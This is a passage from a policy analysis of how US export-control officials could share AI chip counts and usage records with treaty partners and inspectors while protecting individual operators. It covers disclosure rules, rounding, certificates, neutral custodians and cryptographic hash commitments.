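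Statistical agencies test for this with the p-percent rule. A total is too revealing if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a chosen percentage. At a 10 percent threshold, the example country's total fails.

The model clause has a cruder test, which treats a country total as a site record when one operator holds more than half of the chips. It catches the example but makes mistakes in both directions:

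- Two operators have 4,900 chips each and another has 200. Nobody holds more than half, so the total counts as harmless. But either large operator can subtract its own chips and get 5,100, which overstates its competitor's holding by 4 percent.
- One operator has 5,100 chips and dozens of small ones share 4,900. The clause restricts the total, although a small operator with 200 chips would overstate the leader's count by 92 percent.

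Congress should replace the one-half test with the p-percent rule. Removing the companies' names from the total is no substitute. In *Lessner*, Commerce withheld license holders' names partly on the ground that readers could combine them with other available information, according to the opinion on Justia. The 2025 investment law in the U.S. Code lets officials publish "anonymized data" when that serves national security, but they would need to do the same subtraction before deciding that a chip total qualifies.

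**Rounding** helps only if it is coarse. If BIS rounded to the nearest 1,000, Operator B would know that the others hold between 8,800 and 9,799 chips, all within 9 percent of A's count. Rounding to the nearest 5,000 widens the range to between 6,800 and 11,799. B's best guess would be as accurate as before because the true total happens to be a round number, but B could not know that. Coarse rounding also hides growth. If A added 800 chips and the others added none, exact totals of 10,000 and 10,800 would reveal A's expansion, while the rounded figure would be 10,000 in both years. But if the country had 12,400 chips, the rounded figure would also be 10,000, and a rival checking a limit of 12,000 would not see that the country had exceeded it.

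**Suppression** means leaving a figure out, and it is easy to do badly. Suppose BIS withholds the example country's total but reports 50,000 chips for the region and 40,000 for all the other countries in it. The rival can subtract to get 10,000. To prevent that, BIS would have to withhold a second country's total. If that country had 6,000 chips, the rival would learn only that the two together have 16,000. Withholding a second figure is standard practice for published statistics, but it is a poor answer to a treaty partner that asked about one of those two countries.

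**A certificate** works better when the treaty sets a limit. BIS would state each year whether the country has 12,000 chips or fewer, and the rival would learn what it needs to know but very little about Operator A. The treaty has to fix the threshold, because if the rival could choose a new one each time, it could start from a range of 0 to 16,000 chips and halve it with every question. Seven answers would narrow the total to a range of 125 chips.

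Under the June draft, the Secretary could release the exact total after making a determination. For a yearly exchange, the Secretary would need to sign only one determination a year, so it wouldn't matter whether a single determination can cover future data. The likely problem is that a new Secretary could later decline to sign, which would put the United States in breach of its treaty.

Under the model clause, one obstacle remains even after the Senate or Congress has approved the agreement and the Secretary has made the required finding of benefit. Because A has 90 percent of the chips, the total counts as a site record, and BIS could send it only if the agreement names site records. Negotiators who had written "country totals" would discover that they had promised a number the statute doesn't let them send. Read literally, the rule would block a rounded total too, and perhaps even a certificate.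 One more sentence in subsection (e) would fix this:

> The Secretary may instead give a rounded total or a yes-or-no answer that leaves every operator's chip count uncertain by at least 10 percent in either direction.

Under that sentence, the rival receives a yearly certificate if the treaty sets a limit, and a coarsely rounded total if it does not.

### An inspectorate asks about one site after an alarm

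Suppose a treaty has banned large undeclared training runs and set up an international inspectorate. Its power meter at Operator B's building shows the 700 chips running near full load for ten days. The inspectorate's director asks the State Department for B's chip logs and usage records.

BIS should get the latest records from B and its software vendor immediately, before anyone has a reason to edit them. It can then narrow the request, since a year of daily pings from B comes to 255,500 entries and ten days comes to 7,000. Because the alarm is about what the chips were doing rather than where they were, a certificate that all 700 chips replied from the right area can replace even the ten days of entries.

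The inspectorate most needs usage records, but these contain the business of B's customers. A neutral custodian could examine them instead. The custodian could be a person, organization or secured computer that both sides trust to run an agreed test and report only the result. One possible test is compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours used by B's declared jobs with the total its chips could supply. Suppose the chips could supply 168,000 chip-hours in ten days, and the declared jobs accounted for all but 5,000. If the treaty treated anything under 10,000 unexplained chip-hours as too little for a banned run, the custodian would report "below the limit" without giving the inspectorate any customer's name.

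The weak point is verifying that the declared jobs are real. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of them in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, but they say such a facility would be hard to establish. They also think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside readings, such as power use, if a government were trying to hide that work.

A more ambitious design puts a second, secure processor next to the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe how this processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job without revealing either. In a version covered by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the processor sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and counts the chip's operations. Under the June draft, if Commerce later required stronger security mechanisms, it would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. That is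 a reason to prefer designs that report only results.

When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, most of their methods still needed years of research, but they stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In the near term, the custodian would probably be a few auditors who had signed secrecy agreements and read the records in a locked room at B's building.

Even a perfect check would clear only B's site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that these methods work only on monitored chips, so they can't rule out forbidden work in a small, secret data center.

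Under the June draft, Commerce's lawyers would start with what officials promised B when it volunteered its usage records, and that promise is the likely obstacle. The Secretary could release the logs after a determination. The Secretary could probably release the usage records too, but the United States might then owe B compensation, and other operators would stop volunteering theirs. BIS should send the usage records only if B consents. B could also give them directly to the custodian, if its customer contracts allow it.

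Under the model clause, BIS could send both kinds of record if the Senate or Congress had approved an agreement that names the inspectorate and both categories. If B supplied the records before BIS gave notice that it might share them, B would still have to consent. The clause defines chip data as what BIS collects "under the mandate", so a lawyer could argue that the definition excludes records B volunteered. Congress should add "or receives voluntarily in connection with it" to the definition.

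It is less clear whether B should get a warning. Under the chemical weapons law (*22 U.S.C. § 6744*), the government must tell a company that objects to certain disclosures its decision at least 10 days beforehand, unless security or law enforcement needs rule that out. Ten days is a long wait after an alarm, so an agreement could give B 48 hours instead. That is enough time for B to point out customers' names and trade secrets, and BIS would already have its copy of the records.

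### Commit to today's records now

A treaty signed in 2032 might depend on where chips were in 2028. If BIS first produced its 2028 records during the negotiations, the other side would suspect that someone had altered them. BIS can easily guard against that by making a cryptographic commitment to the records in 2028, which makes later changes detectable without revealing the records.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. BIS would publish a hash of its chip record every month. Years later, if Congress had authorized sharing, BIS could hand over the 2028 file, and the partner could compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

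A hash of a short record is easy to crack by guessing. If the record contained only Operator B's name and chip count, a rival could quickly hash the name with every count from 1 to 20,000 and find the match. BIS would therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it revealed the entry.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) presents such a scheme for North Korea, which might refuse to hand over what amounts to a target list at the start of talks. The scheme lets a government reveal one site at a time. It hashes each site's entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one "top hash" is left to publish. The commitment also includes a random number from the other side, which shows that the commitment is no older than that number.

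For the example country, BIS would arrange the three operators' entries and one blank entry in two pairs, A with B and C with the blank. To reveal B's entry later, BIS would supply that entry and its random number, along with the hash of A's entry and the combined hash of C and the blank. The partner could then recompute the top hash without learning anything about A or C. With one entry for each of 10,000 chips, BIS would need to supply only 14 hashes to prove any one entry.

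Philippe and colleagues also give every point on a map grid its own entry, even where there is nothing to declare. A grid over North Korea with points roughly a mile apart has 151,200 entries. If satellite images later show a suspicious building, the government can prove whether its declaration included a site there without revealing any other entry. BIS could answer the same question about an unlisted data center.

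Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, go further by chaining together each warhead's commitments, so that neither side can rewrite its history, and adding zero-knowledge proofs, which show that an update follows the treaty's rules without revealing the update. Their system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as either one does. The code is public, and the team behind the idea showed the State Department a prototype in 2023. A similar proof for chips could show that the entries in a committed record total no more than 12,000, so the rival could check the yearly certificate's arithmetic itself.

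None of this corrects a false record. If C's auditor counted 300 replicas in 2028, the commitment would preserve the wrong number. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to catch false entries. Perry and Zhukov draw on the databases that the two governments use to manage their own warheads, and argue that both governments have strong reasons to keep them accurate. Chip records lack that safeguard because nobody runs a data center from BIS's files, so an error could go unnoticed for years.

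BIS could start publishing commitments with its first records, perhaps in December 2027, without a sharing clause. Readers can learn nothing useful about any company from a properly randomized hash, so BIS has a good argument that publishing one discloses no protected information, although no court has considered the point. BIS would need to store the random numbers carefully, since it could not open a commitment without them. It should also publish only one commitment a month, so that skeptics can't say it prepared several versions and opened the convenient one. BIS would also need a record to commit to, such as a chip registry, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as feasible in the near term.

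### Signs that a lawful scheme is failing

A scheme can comply with every law and still produce nothing useful. The yearly audit in the model clause is a good time to check for this.

| Failure | Early signs |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the authority | After a year, Commerce has designated no agencies or the disclosure log is empty, while allied officers still phone their contacts informally |
| Blanket classification | BIS has closed most new records to foreigners, and its refusals cite a marking without a reason |
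| Companies send less | Operators switch from pings to attestations, leave optional fields blank or stop volunteering usage records |
| Leaks | Chips vanish soon after one agency's inquiries, or a competitor's sales pitch quotes an unpublished count |
| Partners doubt the data they get | They ask for full logs after agreeing to summaries, or insist on choosing the sites |

An empty log could mean that nobody needed help, so auditors should also count the requests BIS received and check how long each took. The antitrust power led to only one agreement, with Australia, which suggests that this power could also go largely unused. BIS may also lack the staff to answer requests. Avellar and Grunewald write that the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 would not fully close its resource gap.

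Country totals won't show that companies are sending fewer entries. If Operator B replaced daily pings with a yearly audit, its entries would fall from 255,500 a year to 700, but BIS would still report 10,000 chips in the country. BIS should track the number of entries per chip and ask B why it changed before assuming bad faith.

Leaks are hard to prove from a few cases, since smugglers move chips for many reasons. But if chips disappeared after a quarter of one customs service's inquiries and hardly ever after other services' inquiries, BIS would have grounds to stop answering that service while BIS investigated.

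The most likely problem with a rival is that it will doubt data Washington selected, and sending more data Washington selected won't remove that doubt. Suppose 10 of 100 site records are false. If US officials pick the 10 sites that the rival may check, they can avoid every false one. If the rival picks 10 at random, it has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. Philippe and colleagues expect random selection to build more confidence, though they note that the government opening its records may prefer to start with sites the other side already knows about. The parties could start that way and move to random selection once a few inspections have matched the committed records.
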